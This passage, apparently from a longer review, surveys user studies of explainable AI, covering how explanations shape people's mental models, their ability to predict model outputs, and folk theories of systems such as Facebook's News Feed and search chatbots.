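Pr(*c*) is the folder's share of all the messages the program has learned from. Pr(*w* | *c*) is how common the word *w* is in that folder, and *f* is the number of times the word appears in the new message. Suppose the hockey folder has six messages and the baseball folder has four. A new message contains one word from the program's vocabulary, "stanley", which is three times as common in the hockey folder. The odds in favour of hockey are 6/4 × 3, or 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 82 per cent.

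EluciDebug showed the words as a cloud, with larger type for stronger evidence, and the folder sizes as a bar graph. In a separate chart, users could add words, remove them or drag a bar to change a word's importance. Dragging the hockey bar for "stanley" up made the program treat the word as if it had appeared more often in hockey messages. Doubling the word's ratio to six would raise the odds to 9 to 1. Users could undo any change, and arrows showed which predictions had become more or less confident.

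After half an hour, participants took a paper test about a similar classifier for swimming and tennis. They predicted how it would sort 12 short messages and gave their reasons. The researchers graded only the reasons, so that lucky guesses wouldn't count, and they didn't know which version each person had used. People who had used the full program averaged 15.8 out of 24, and the others averaged 10.4.

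Most of that gap came from four messages whose classification depended on a word with no obvious link to either sport. The group with explanations scored 6.8 out of 8 on these, compared with 2.8 for the other group. But during the test, the group with explanations could look up the unexpected words in a chart of important words like the one in EluciDebug. Neither the other group nor AuPair's users had such help. The result shows that people could read the chart, which is useful, but it is weaker evidence of what they had learned.

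The questions about folder sizes are more revealing, because a chart of words would not help answer them. The group with explanations averaged 1.8 out of 8 and the other group 0.6, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.099). Most people in both groups got none right. EluciDebug had shown the folder sizes in its explanation of every prediction, but most people either ignored them or did not see why they mattered.

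Users rated the full program 4.8 out of 6 for helpfulness, compared with 4.3 for the basic version (p = 0.006), and the researchers found no difference in workload. Two people with the basic version called it annoying, and both connected this with not knowing how it made its predictions. People who saw more of the system's reasoning gave it better ratings, but they also had better tools. They labelled 47 messages on average, compared with 182 in the other group, and their classifiers were more accurate at the end. They might have preferred the full program because it got better results with less tedious work, whether or not they understood it.

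Kulesza and colleagues suspect that explanations and correction tools depend on each other. They predict that explanations will frustrate people who cannot correct the system, because these users will see what is wrong but not what to do about it. Their experiment could not test this because one group had both features and the other had neither. To separate the effects, researchers would need two more groups, one with only explanations and one with only correction tools.

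The earlier experiments do not show how people react to explanations of a system they can't change, because everyone who used AuPair or AutoCoder could correct it. The AutoCoder study does show that people can still be frustrated when they are able to correct a system. Being able to correct it may even add to their frustration if the corrections make the system worse.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) comes closer to testing correction separately. The model used concepts, which are features that people can recognize, and some participants could intervene by changing them. These participants rated their own understanding of the explanations slightly higher than participants who could not intervene, but the differences between groups were small. A few people intervened far more than others, two of them almost 60 times, and people that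 keen may also be more inclined to say that they understand.

### Recent tests of comprehension

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested comprehension directly, with mixed results. Explanations seem to help most when they contain something people could not have worked out themselves.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), participants had to work out why a software agent had run into trouble after a change to its surroundings, building their answers from lists of objects and verbs. When the change had moved an object that the agent needed, 86 per cent of people with explanations identified the cause, compared with 33 per cent of those without. When something blocked a needed object, the figures were 62 and 27 per cent. When the change had removed an object that the agent did not need, they were 27 and 3 per cent. The group with explanations was also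 more satisfied, although the survey measured satisfaction with the explanations rather than with the agent.

Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, found no such benefit. Their 271 participants saw how five imaginary friends had rated ten restaurants and which one a recommender had chosen for the group. The recommender followed one of three rules. For example, the friends might rate one restaurant 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, and another 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3. A rule that adds up the ratings picks the first, as does one that counts ratings above 3. The third rule, "least misery", picks the second because its lowest rating is higher.

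Some participants also saw a sentence explaining the choice, and some saw the sentence with a bar chart. Everyone then answered six questions in which they had to choose the right recommendation for a new group, decide which change would alter a recommendation, or spot mistakes. Neither explanation improved their scores or how well they felt they understood the recommender, but the rule the recommender followed affected both.

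This may be because the people without explanations could already see all the ratings and the chosen restaurant, and the rules were simple enough to work out from a few examples. The sentence explaining "least misery" was also rather vague. It told people that nobody in the group had a real problem with the restaurant, but not that the recommender compares the lowest ratings. A clearer sentence might have helped more.

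A study of house prices shows how much the choice of test matters. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate prices with a model's help. One group saw no explanations, and another saw how important each feature was. The other two saw counterfactual explanations, which describe how a house would have to differ for the model to predict a different price. One of these groups saw a single value for each feature, such as a floor area of 120 square metres, and the other saw a range, such as 110 to 130.

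When participants could see the model's prediction, those who saw ranges estimated the true price more accurately than those who saw no explanation (p < 0.05). Röber and colleagues take this as evidence that they understood the model better. But they may have done better because they stayed closer to the model's figure, since participants generally made larger errors on their own than when they followed the model. The same group was also more willing to let the model decide in a later task. When participants had to estimate what the model would predict for new houses, without seeing its predictions or any explanations, none of the earlier explanations made a significant difference. That task is a better test of understanding because participants can't do well by copying the model's prediction.

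Shymanski and colleagues also ruled out copying in their Social Security experiment, which gave useful explanations, empty ones or none to groups of 63 people each. The useful explanations led to smaller errors than the empty ones (p = 0.0025). Their advantage over no explanation was less clear, as it was significant for the bonus participants earned (p = 0.036) but not for the average error (p = 0.073). Bad mistakes affect the two measures differently, because an answer four years out already earned no bonus, while larger errors kept raising the average.

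People were just as satisfied with the empty explanations as with the useful ones. In this experiment at least, better understanding did not affect satisfaction, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown which group had learned something. This is a reason for caution about *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), in which 128 people looked at visual explanations of AI systems with and without an added explanation written by a language model. People rated their own understanding and trust higher with the added text, but these were only self-ratings. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites earlier work in which people's ratings of how explainable a system was correlated strongly with their trust in it, but only modestly with their accuracy on the task.

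## Experiments that ask users to predict a model's output

Asking a user to predict a system's output is a stricter test than asking how well she understands the system, because researchers can compare her prediction with the actual output. The test only works if she cannot see the output first, as in the task where Röber and colleagues hid the model's prices.

Suppose a model prices a flat by adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracting a fixed $250,000. A user studies these figures and then sees a new flat with two bathrooms and 1,000 square feet. The model's output is:

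(2 × $350,000) + (1,000 × $1,000) − $250,000 = $1,450,000

She predicts $1,400,000 and the model's output is $1,450,000, so her error is $50,000. The flat sold for $1,200,000, but this doesn't affect her score. A neighbour who ignores the model and predicts the exact sale price has an error of $250,000, because the error is measured against the model's output.

### Visible and hidden house-price models

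The prices per bathroom and per square foot come from a real model that Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues used in four experiments with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood. About a fifth of them had no model. The researchers randomly assigned the others a model that used either two features or eight, with its figures either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same flats, and the two models gave the same outputs for nearly all of them.

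After ten practice flats, participants predicted the model's output for new ones. Their simulation error was |*m* − *u*ₘ|, where *m* is the model's output and *u*ₘ is the user's prediction of it. People who could see the two-feature model's figures had the smallest errors (p < 0.001). People who could see the eight-feature model's figures had the largest errors, larger even than those of people who saw no figures. The researchers had not planned that comparison, but the second experiment showed the same pattern.

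The figures stayed on the screen during the test, so the two-feature group may have succeeded partly by doing arithmetic. A pilot for the third experiment gives better evidence of learning. Participants estimated each flat's price before the model appeared, and those who had the visible two-feature model gave estimates closer to its output than the others did, probably because they had learned its figures from earlier flats.

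Participants also gave their own estimate of each price after seeing the model's. The model was more accurate than they were, so following it would have improved their estimates. But for ordinary flats, people with the visible two-feature model followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature one.

The researchers then tested whether people noticed a large mistake in the model's price for an invented flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. With the figures in the example above, the model would price it at about $1.5 million, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom however few bedrooms there are. People who could see the model's figures corrected this price less than people who could not (p = 0.003). The result was the same in the second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices scaled down to typical US levels.

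In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they heard about the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the figures made people worse at correcting the mistake only if they had not been warned.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the figures overloaded people, so they missed the odd layout. But the model in the fourth experiment had only two features, which is not much to take in. People may instead have found the price more convincing because they could see how it was calculated. The warning does not help distinguish these explanations, because it also told people to take the layout into account. Either way, predicting a model's output is a different skill from judging it. Someone who correctly predicts that the model will price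 a one-bedroom flat at $1.5 million still needs to know something about flats to see that the price is absurd.

### Explaining a game-playing agent

Unlike a house-price model, an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) usually has no formula that people can read. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of explaining such an agent. The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game and chose 14 times which of several forts, cities and other tanks to attack. None of the 124 participants was a computer science major or had taken a course on AI.

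The first kind of explanation, reward bars, showed the future score that the agent expected. For each possible attack *a* in a game state *s*, the agent estimated six types of future reward and added them together:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) + … + *Q*₆(*s*, *a*)

It then chose the attack with the highest total. Suppose it expected that attacking a large fort would earn 90 points for damaging the enemy and lose 30 for damage to its own side, while attacking a small fort would earn 50 and lose 5. It would attack the large fort, which had a total of 60 points compared with 45 for the small one, and the bars would show the gains and losses behind each total.

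The second kind, saliency maps, showed how much each object affected the agent's estimates. The researchers changed one property of an object, such as its size, and measured how much the estimates changed. The larger the change in the estimates, the brighter the object appeared on the map.

One group saw the bars, another the maps, a third both and a fourth neither. At each decision, participants predicted the target and then saw the agent's choice, along with any explanation their group received. At the end they described how the agent worked. The researchers gave a quarter of the marks for each of four ideas: that the agent acts consistently, tries to maximize its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a little for subtler points and subtracted a little for misconceptions.

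Only the group that saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). The bars seem to have helped more than the maps. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen bars scored higher than people who had not (p = 0.012), while the same comparison for maps gave p = 0.086. But people who saw bars also reported more mental demand than people who saw only maps.

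The prediction results were less favourable. At three decisions, the group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy of the four groups, and the group with neither had the highest. At one of these decisions, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health. A participant with both explanations tried to combine the tank's own health, the targets' allegiance and the targets' health, and predicted wrongly.

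Anderson and colleagues think this group had too much information to process, and its complaints about time pressure support this explanation. But with four groups and 14 decisions, each group would come last three or four times by chance, so the predictions alone are weak evidence that the extra information did harm. None of the groups seemed to get better at predicting over the session.

The reward bars were most useful where people's common-sense predictions were wrong. When an enemy tank threatened a friendly city, most participants expected the agent to attack the tank, and 77 per cent predicted one such decision incorrectly. About two-thirds of those who predicted it correctly had seen reward bars. None of the agent's six rewards was for hitting a tank, and participants could see this from the bars.

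*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reported that saliency maps were no more helpful than plain screenshots for predicting the moves of an agent playing Pacman. The maps did change what people expected. In one situation, 75 per cent of the screenshot group predicted that Pacman would go left, and nearly all of them mentioned a cherry there. In the saliency group, 60 per cent predicted that it would keep going down.

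### Comparing explanation methods

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested which of five explanation methods help people predict a model's output. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used a person's census record to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics.

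In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. Next they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. The model got half of the new cases wrong, so knowing the right answers did not help. The counterfactual test also had two rounds, but students predicted how the model would respond to an altered version of an input they could see.

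Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted about 63 per cent of the outputs for reviews and 71 per cent for income. The table shows the change in their accuracy afterwards, in percentage points with both tests combined, and their ratings of the explanations of the income model on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Method | What the user sees | Change, reviews | Change, income | Rating, income |
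|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for the features that mattered most near this input | +1.0 | +11.3 | 5.4 |
| Anchor | A rule that usually guarantees this output | +1.7 | +5.0 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | A similar known case, with the important features | +3.7 | +1.7 | 4.2 |
| Decision boundary | A series of small edits that reverses the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | 4.6 |
| Composite | A combination of all four | +3.8 | +0.3 | 5.1 |

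Only LIME's gain on the income data was significant (p = 0.014). When the researchers combined the two kinds of data and analyzed each test separately, the prototype method improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points (p = 0.032) but did not help in the forward test. Students could look at the explanations during the counterfactual test but had to remember them during the forward test, which some said was difficult.

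One of the altered reviews shows how an explanation can help. The original was "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model judged positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment", the words LIME weighted most positively. Of the six predictions from students who used LIME or the prototype method, three were right before students saw the explanations and five afterwards.

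Both significant results need some caution. With 20 such comparisons, one would probably fall below 0.05 by chance. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for part of any gain. The small changes for most methods suggest practice did not help much, though.

Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how accurately they guessed the model's output. Students rated whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", so the ratings measured how well they felt they understood it. They rated the composite explanations highly, but those explanations did not clearly improve their accuracy. For the reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so Hase and Bansal could not rule out a modest link. Still, anyone choosing an explanation method by its ratings could easily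 choose one that doesn't help.

### Seeing errors or successes first

All of these experiments assume that a user's mental model depends on what she has seen, but the order may matter too. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) asked 110 students to check whether kitchen staff had followed a list of rules, using a tool that searched cooking videos for actions such as cutting a carrot. Four rules involved things the tool recognized reliably, and four involved things it tended to miss or misidentify, such as pineapples. Some students saw the tool's strengths first and others saw its weaknesses first. About half of each group also saw explanations.

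Students who met the weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules than those who met the strengths first, probably because they relied more on their own judgement. But they later underestimated the tool's accuracy at the things it did well. Students who met the strengths first judged those abilities better, though this does not necessarily mean they had a better mental model overall, since a generally good impression of the tool would also have raised their estimates. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they judged the tool's weaknesses.

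The students also predicted whether the tool would match particular video frames to a search. They were right 60 per cent of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but those who had seen explanations were significantly more confident in their predictions. Explanations also did not remove the effect of a good or bad start.

First impressions may affect people who know the subject more than those who don't. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) describes an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. As Nourani and colleagues summarize it, people familiar with the subject trusted a system significantly less after a bad first impression, while novices adjusted their trust as they saw more of the system.

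Later work suggests that the order effect is not universal. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs in which a box marked where a supposed AI had found a face, and they confirmed or moved the box. In the first experiment, the boxes were right 60 per cent of the time overall in every group. Accuracy rose from 40 per cent in the first half to 80 per cent in the second for one group, fell from 80 to 40 for another, and stayed constant for a third.

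The order had a small effect on how much people agreed with the model within a session, but no effect on how accurate or trustworthy they thought it was. Pesenti and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict the model's output, so their result does not directly contradict the earlier one. In the cooking study, students chose which videos to inspect, so a bad start could also change what they looked at next. In the face experiment, everyone saw the same images, so the order had fewer ways to affect what people learned.

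### Prediction studies from 2025 and 2026

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how correct an explanation must be to help users. They showed 200 people jagged curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. There was no AI, and the class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained an added peak or an added dip. The rest of the curve had peaks and dips of similar size, so people needed highlighting to know where to look. For one group, the highlighting covered the right stretch exactly. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting so that it overlapped the right stretch by 85, 70 or 55 per cent.

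After 20 practice curves with feedback, people predicted the class of 20 more. Average accuracy was 69 per cent with fully sound explanations, then 63, 54 and 53 per cent as soundness fell, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The difference between full and 85 per cent soundness was inconclusive. In the two least sound conditions, nobody got more than 75 per cent right, so people learned almost nothing even from explanations that were mostly accurate. Many people stayed close to chance even when the highlighting was fully sound.

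This experiment partly confirms what Hase and Bansal found about ratings. People's ratings were moderately related to their accuracy when the explanations were fully sound (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43), but mostly unrelated otherwise. In the least sound condition, 37 per cent still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent in the fully sound one. People's sense that they understand seems to be least reliable when the explanations are poor, and users usually can't tell when they are.

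Explanations can produce much larger gains when they describe a pattern in words. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people watched part of an agent's path, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted the action again. When a language model had written the explanation using the researchers' method, the odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high as with no explanation or with two simpler kinds. Explanations written by human experts did not produce significantly different results. However, both predictions were about the same action, so people may have taken the answer from the explanation. Hase and Bansal avoided this in their forward test by asking people only about cases that had not been explained.

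Predicting the language model itself is harder. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, a 2023 model, would answer yes-or-no questions. Participants first saw its answer to one question and predicted its answer to a variation. They then did the same with GPT-4's explanation in view. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. The study used 50 original questions with seven variations of each, so the two-point gain could easily be due to chance.

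Some explanations helped because they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, while others were persuasive but irrelevant. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how a plausible detail can distract people from a simpler, correct guess.

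They also had language models make the same kind of predictions. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model by about 30 percentage points and of a stronger one by about 15, far more than they helped people. On the questions people had answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time. On this evidence, replacing human participants with language models would save money but greatly exaggerate how much explanations help people.

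The newer experiments do not overturn the earlier finding that explanations sometimes help people predict a model but often do not. The GPT-4 result resembles the cooking-video result, in which explanations made people more confident but hardly more accurate.

### Prediction without understanding

Someone who has seen the house-price model value a 900-square-foot flat at $1.3 million and an 1,100-square-foot one at $1.5 million can guess $1.4 million for a flat in between without knowing that bathrooms affect the price. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, tests predictions on inputs that differ from the examples, to try to keep such guesses from succeeding. The flat with three bathrooms similarly revealed a mistake that ordinary flats would not have. People who could not see the model's figures predicted too low a price for it, apparently because they assumed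 that the model would adjust for the odd layout.

People with the wrong idea of how a model works can still score well on a prediction test, even one that rules out simple guessing. Baer and colleagues asked participants what pattern the AI had used. Of the 23 people who saw fully sound explanations and correctly predicted at least 80 per cent of the classes, only 12 named the right pattern, while nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some may have known the pattern but struggled to put it into words, since jagged curves are hard to describe.

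*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski et al., 2026) found a closer link between mental models and prediction among 1,250 people. Those whose mental model fully matched the algorithm's real objective predicted 97.5 per cent of its behaviour. Only 11 per cent of participants had a model that matched closely or completely, so working out the objective was much harder than applying it. Yet 8 per cent of participants predicted at least 80 per cent of the algorithm's behaviour with a model that matched poorly or not at all.

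Conversely, a person may understand a system but be unable to calculate its output. Someone who can see the coefficients of the eight-feature house-price model may know how it works, but to predict a price she has to do eight multiplications and add up the results. A large simulation error could therefore reflect a misunderstanding of the model or poor mental arithmetic. Giving participants a calculator would help separate the two. Researchers could also ask which of two flats the model would price higher when they differ only in the number of bathrooms, since that takes knowledge of the model but hardly any arithmetic.

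## Interviews and field studies of how users revise their beliefs

Some people predict a system's output well but misunderstand how it works. A prediction test doesn't show where the misunderstanding came from or how the person responds when the system contradicts it. To learn that, researchers have to ask people to explain the system in their own words, preferably more than once. In one six-week office study that did this, participants corrected some details but mostly kept their original theories.

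### Six weeks with a door display

Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007), in *How it Works*, studied a system that estimated whether managers in a university's human resources department were free to talk. A screen outside each of four offices showed the estimate as a colour on a scale from red ("do not disturb") to green. A statistical model of each manager made the estimate from typing, mouse movements, open computer windows, nearby wireless networks and sound. To train the models, the researchers had asked each manager once an hour for three months how open they were to interruption.

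Nine of the managers' staff took part, none of whom knew anything about programming or machine learning. One left after two weeks. The researchers interviewed the other eight five times, once before the screens went up and then roughly once a week. They asked participants what the system could sense, which inputs mattered most, how it turned them into a colour, and how their explanation fitted what they had seen at the door. One group saw only the colour. For the other group, the screen also listed up to three inputs behind the current estimate, such as talking in the room.

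People became more accurate about the inputs, but only by dropping wrong ones. They named 2.1 correct inputs on average in the first week and 2.0 in the last, while the total number they named fell significantly (p < 0.05). Their reasons for ruling out inputs were not always good. One person correctly ruled out cameras, but only because they seemed "too Big Brother". Another ruled out sound because the display hadn't changed after she talked with her manager in the office. That was a sensible test, but the system did use sound.

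The list of inputs on the screen made no measurable difference. When people learned of a new input from it, they had nearly always forgotten it by the next interview, unless the input was sound. But each group had only four people, and the groups worked in different buildings, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit.

People's theories of how the system combined its inputs varied widely and hardly changed. Two people imagined a series of yes-or-no rules about whether the computer was on, whether the manager was on the phone, and whether there were voices in the room. Two thought the system recognized what the manager was doing and looked up how important it was. The three who came closest to the truth, two of whom had seen only the colour, thought it compared current activity with the manager's past average.

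The eighth participant believed throughout that the manager set the colour by hand from inside the office, reasoning that a computer could hardly judge something so subtle. When the screen was red but the manager was free, this participant suggested that the manager had finished a task but not yet pressed the key. The screen listed the inputs behind each estimate, but the participant took the list as the manager's justification for the colour.

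Others patched their theories. One person decided that a calendar appointment overrode everything else, although the system never read the calendar entries. Another added a "confused" state to explain why the display kept changing colour.

Tullio and colleagues thought the wrong kind of information on the screen was a more likely explanation for this than "cognitive lockup", in which experienced operators fit a fault into the model they already have. The screen named inputs but never showed how the system combined them or what it had learned from the three months of training. The researchers doubted that it was cognitive lockup because several participants had little confidence in their own accounts even at the end.

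That is plausible, because a list of inputs is compatible with nearly all of the participants' theories. Kulesza and colleagues later cited the study as evidence that users often try to fit contradictory evidence into their existing mental model, and argued that designers should therefore help users form a correct model quickly. The "remote control" participant did this, but most of the others saw little that clearly contradicted their theories. The interviews may also have made the theories more stable, since someone who has explained a theory three times may feel committed to it. Participants also rarely compared theories with colleagues, partly because some worried that it would be "cheating".

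More use did not help in the AuPair experiment either, where average understanding stayed about the same over five days.

### Four versions of an explanation

A fuller explanation might change someone's theory when a list of inputs is not enough. Kulesza and colleagues tested this in 2013 with their recommender that used 15 similar listeners and 100 decision trees. Seventeen people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science, each listened to up to eight recommended songs. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four sets of explanations on paper.

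| Version | Reason given for each song | Similar listeners shown | Confidence figure | Flow chart | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Some of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Medium | One tree | 10 | Yes | No | 5 |
| Sound but incomplete | Some of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No | 4 |
| Complete but unsound | One feature | 15 | Yes | Yes | 4 |

The single tree and the single feature came from simpler models that imitated the 100 trees. The one-feature model is called a "stump" because it is a tree with only one test. Everyone also had a complete list of the features the recommender could use.

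When people explained a recommendation, they earned credit for naming a feature the recommender used, saying that it combined several features, or explaining that it found artists through similar listeners. They lost credit for naming features it did not use or misdescribing the process. Each kind of statement counted at most once per song. A questionnaire at the end also counted towards the score.

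People with the sound and complete version got three of the four highest scores, while most people with the medium version scored near the bottom. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the sound and complete version to overwhelm people with information and the medium version to strike the best balance. The scoring may partly explain the medium version's low scores, because the researchers counted it as an error to say that the computer followed a single path through a decision tree. A person who accurately repeated the medium explanation could therefore lose credit.

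With 17 people, the ranking is only suggestive. If the versions had made no difference, a particular group of four would still take at least three of the top four places about 2 per cent of the time. But the researchers had not predicted which group would do so, and the chance that any of the four groups would is about 12 per cent. The study provides better evidence of how people used the explanations than of which version is best.

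Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness matters more than soundness. People given either of the two complete versions named an average of 5.5 correct features and 4.6 incorrect ones, compared with 4.3 correct and 6.3 incorrect for everyone else. The evidence about soundness is harder to interpret because everyone with the least sound explanations also had the most complete ones, while half the people with the most sound explanations had the least complete ones.

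The researchers suspected that the detailed trees distracted people from the flow chart, because people with the trees looked at it 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for people with the stump. But half the people with the trees never received a flow chart. If the average includes them, those who did receive one looked at it about 1.6 times, so the trees may not have distracted anyone.

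The unsound version made people suspicious. The three lowest trust scores came from people who had it, and one of them could not understand why the explanation "keeps going back to" loudness. They correctly sensed that the explanation was inaccurate, but they also thought it left out important information, although it covered nearly everything. According to the abstract, very low soundness also increased mental demand, but the paper gives no separate figure for this, and the same group was the most positive that the explanations were worth the effort.

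With every version, people assumed that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. All 17 participants did this at some point. One had read the full list of features several times and still asked whether the computer knew the lyrics. Only two people mentioned the confidence figure, once each. People focused far more on individual features than on the process. Few consulted the flow chart, but half of those who did then described the process correctly, a higher rate than for any other explanation.

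People with better mental models tended to be slightly less satisfied with the recommendations. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that people were motivated to learn by the hope of better recommendations, which would mean that their dissatisfaction came before their understanding. Understanding could also have made people harder to please. Kulesza and colleagues give no figure for the relationship, but in a group this small a correlation would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so chance could probably explain a slight one.

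### Discovering that Facebook filters the feed

Users of commercial platforms usually have no explanation to read, so they make up their own informal accounts, which researchers call folk theories. The most basic mistake is not realizing that there is an algorithm. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, and found that 25 did not know that the site filtered their News Feed. These 25 believed that every friend's post appeared there, and that if they missed one, they had scrolled past it.

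Years of membership made no noticeable difference to whether people knew about the filter, but active use did. Everyone who visited more than 20 times a day knew, and so did all seven people who managed a Facebook page or group. Page managers could see how many people each post had reached, which led them to suspect that Facebook was choosing who saw it. An "experienced user" may therefore have used a system for years without learning about something as important as the filter.

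The researchers then showed each person every post their friends had made, with the hidden ones marked. Fifteen of the people who had not known about the filter were very surprised. Some had assumed that a friend whose posts they didn't see had left Facebook, or had chosen not to share posts with them. Nineteen of the 40, including some who already knew, were dissatisfied or angry.

Most calmed down as they looked through the hidden posts, many of which were birthday greetings and other exchanges between friends. By the end of the session, 21 people had come to appreciate the filter. When they could rearrange the results, they moved only 17 per cent of the posts between "shown" and "hidden". They were much less happy with how often particular friends appeared, and moved 43 per cent of their friends to a different category.

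Two to six months later, 30 people answered a follow-up email. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the News Feed as before, and six were less satisfied, mainly because they worried about what they were missing. One person felt "less snubbed" when a post got no response, since the filter might have hidden it. Another had stopped using Facebook because its secrecy felt like lying.

Eslami and colleagues write that knowledge of the algorithm increased satisfaction over time, but their figures don't support so strong a claim. The 24 include people whose satisfaction did not change, and there was no comparison group. Ten of the original 40 people did not reply, so the share who became less satisfied could be anywhere from 15 to 40 per cent. The interviews do show that people's first reactions can differ from how they feel an hour later, so a study that collects a single rating straight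 after an explanation may miss a later change.

Participants had learned that the filter existed and what it hid, but not how it selected what to hide. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), which also draws on interviews with 40 Facebook users, describes ten folk theories of how this selection worked. Nobody could score these theories for accuracy the way Tullio's team scored beliefs about the door display, because Facebook's rules were secret.

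The rules that determine who sees a post also change. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, followed 25 LGBTQ+ social media users, who can be harmed if they are wrong about who sees a post, for seven weeks. Among other tasks, participants drew how a post reaches its audience on a platform and listed changes they had noticed over the years. One participant's drawing described the central step only as "internet magic", while another's showed a chain of if-then rules that included software for analysing images.

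Everyone had noticed changes to features. People with detailed theories often learned of them by using a new feature or hearing about it from friends, while people with simple theories relied mostly on what looked different on the screen. People with simple theories would presumably find it harder to detect a ranking change that wasn't visible there. Tullio's team kept their system fixed during the study so that they could compare users' beliefs with a correct answer that didn't change. A real platform can change over time, so users may have to revise theories that were once correct.

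### Systems that people don't wonder about

Facebook users cared about the filter because it hid their friends and family. With less important systems, people may not want to know more. For *Are Explanations Always Important?*, Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012) interviewed 21 people about everyday systems whose mistakes had minor consequences, then had 14 people keep a diary for two weeks. The diarists wanted an explanation in only 7 per cent of their entries. Interviewees tended to expect reading an explanation to take more effort than it was worth, and some systems made sense to them without one.

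People in a laboratory study read explanations because a researcher gives them the explanations and expects a response. The diaries suggest that most would skip them at home. Kulesza and colleagues attribute this lack of interest to Bunt's participants being unable to change how the systems reasoned. Their own participants, who were thinking about how their feedback might improve the recommendations, were more willing to make the effort. But 7 per cent is an average over many ordinary moments, and a person who never wonders why a film appeared in her list may still want to know why a message from her sister is missing.

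### Beliefs about chatbots

Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, interviewed 16 people who already used chatbots to look things up. Most were highly educated, and several were computer scientists. They could usually say that a language model had learned from a large amount of text, but few could use this to explain a particular answer. One participant first said that the chatbot calculated the probability of the next word, and later said that it looked for suitable material in a "database".

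The participants then searched for information with four versions of a chatbot built on GPT-4, thinking aloud as they worked. The simplest version gave only an answer. The next added links to sources, the third also showed the search query the chatbot had written, and the fourth also stated whether the answer matched the sources. People liked the links and used them to check answers, but only three, who already knew more than most, worked out from the links alone that the chatbot was searching the web. Some of the others had seen chatbots invent links or add them afterwards, so they had reason to be unsure what the links meant. As with the door display, people fitted the new information into what they already believed.

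Average satisfaction with the four versions, in order of increasing transparency, was 5.00, 4.60, 3.38 and 4.33 out of 7. Degachi and colleagues suggest that transparency made people more aware of the chatbot's errors. One participant opened a link for a question about identifying mushrooms, found the page had nothing to do with mushrooms, and started to doubt the other sources too.

These figures are weak evidence that experienced users become less satisfied with more transparency. Everyone used the versions in the same order, so tiredness or an earlier bad answer could have lowered the later ratings. The researchers did not test whether the differences could be due to chance, and satisfaction rose again with the most transparent version. The study also included no new users for comparison.

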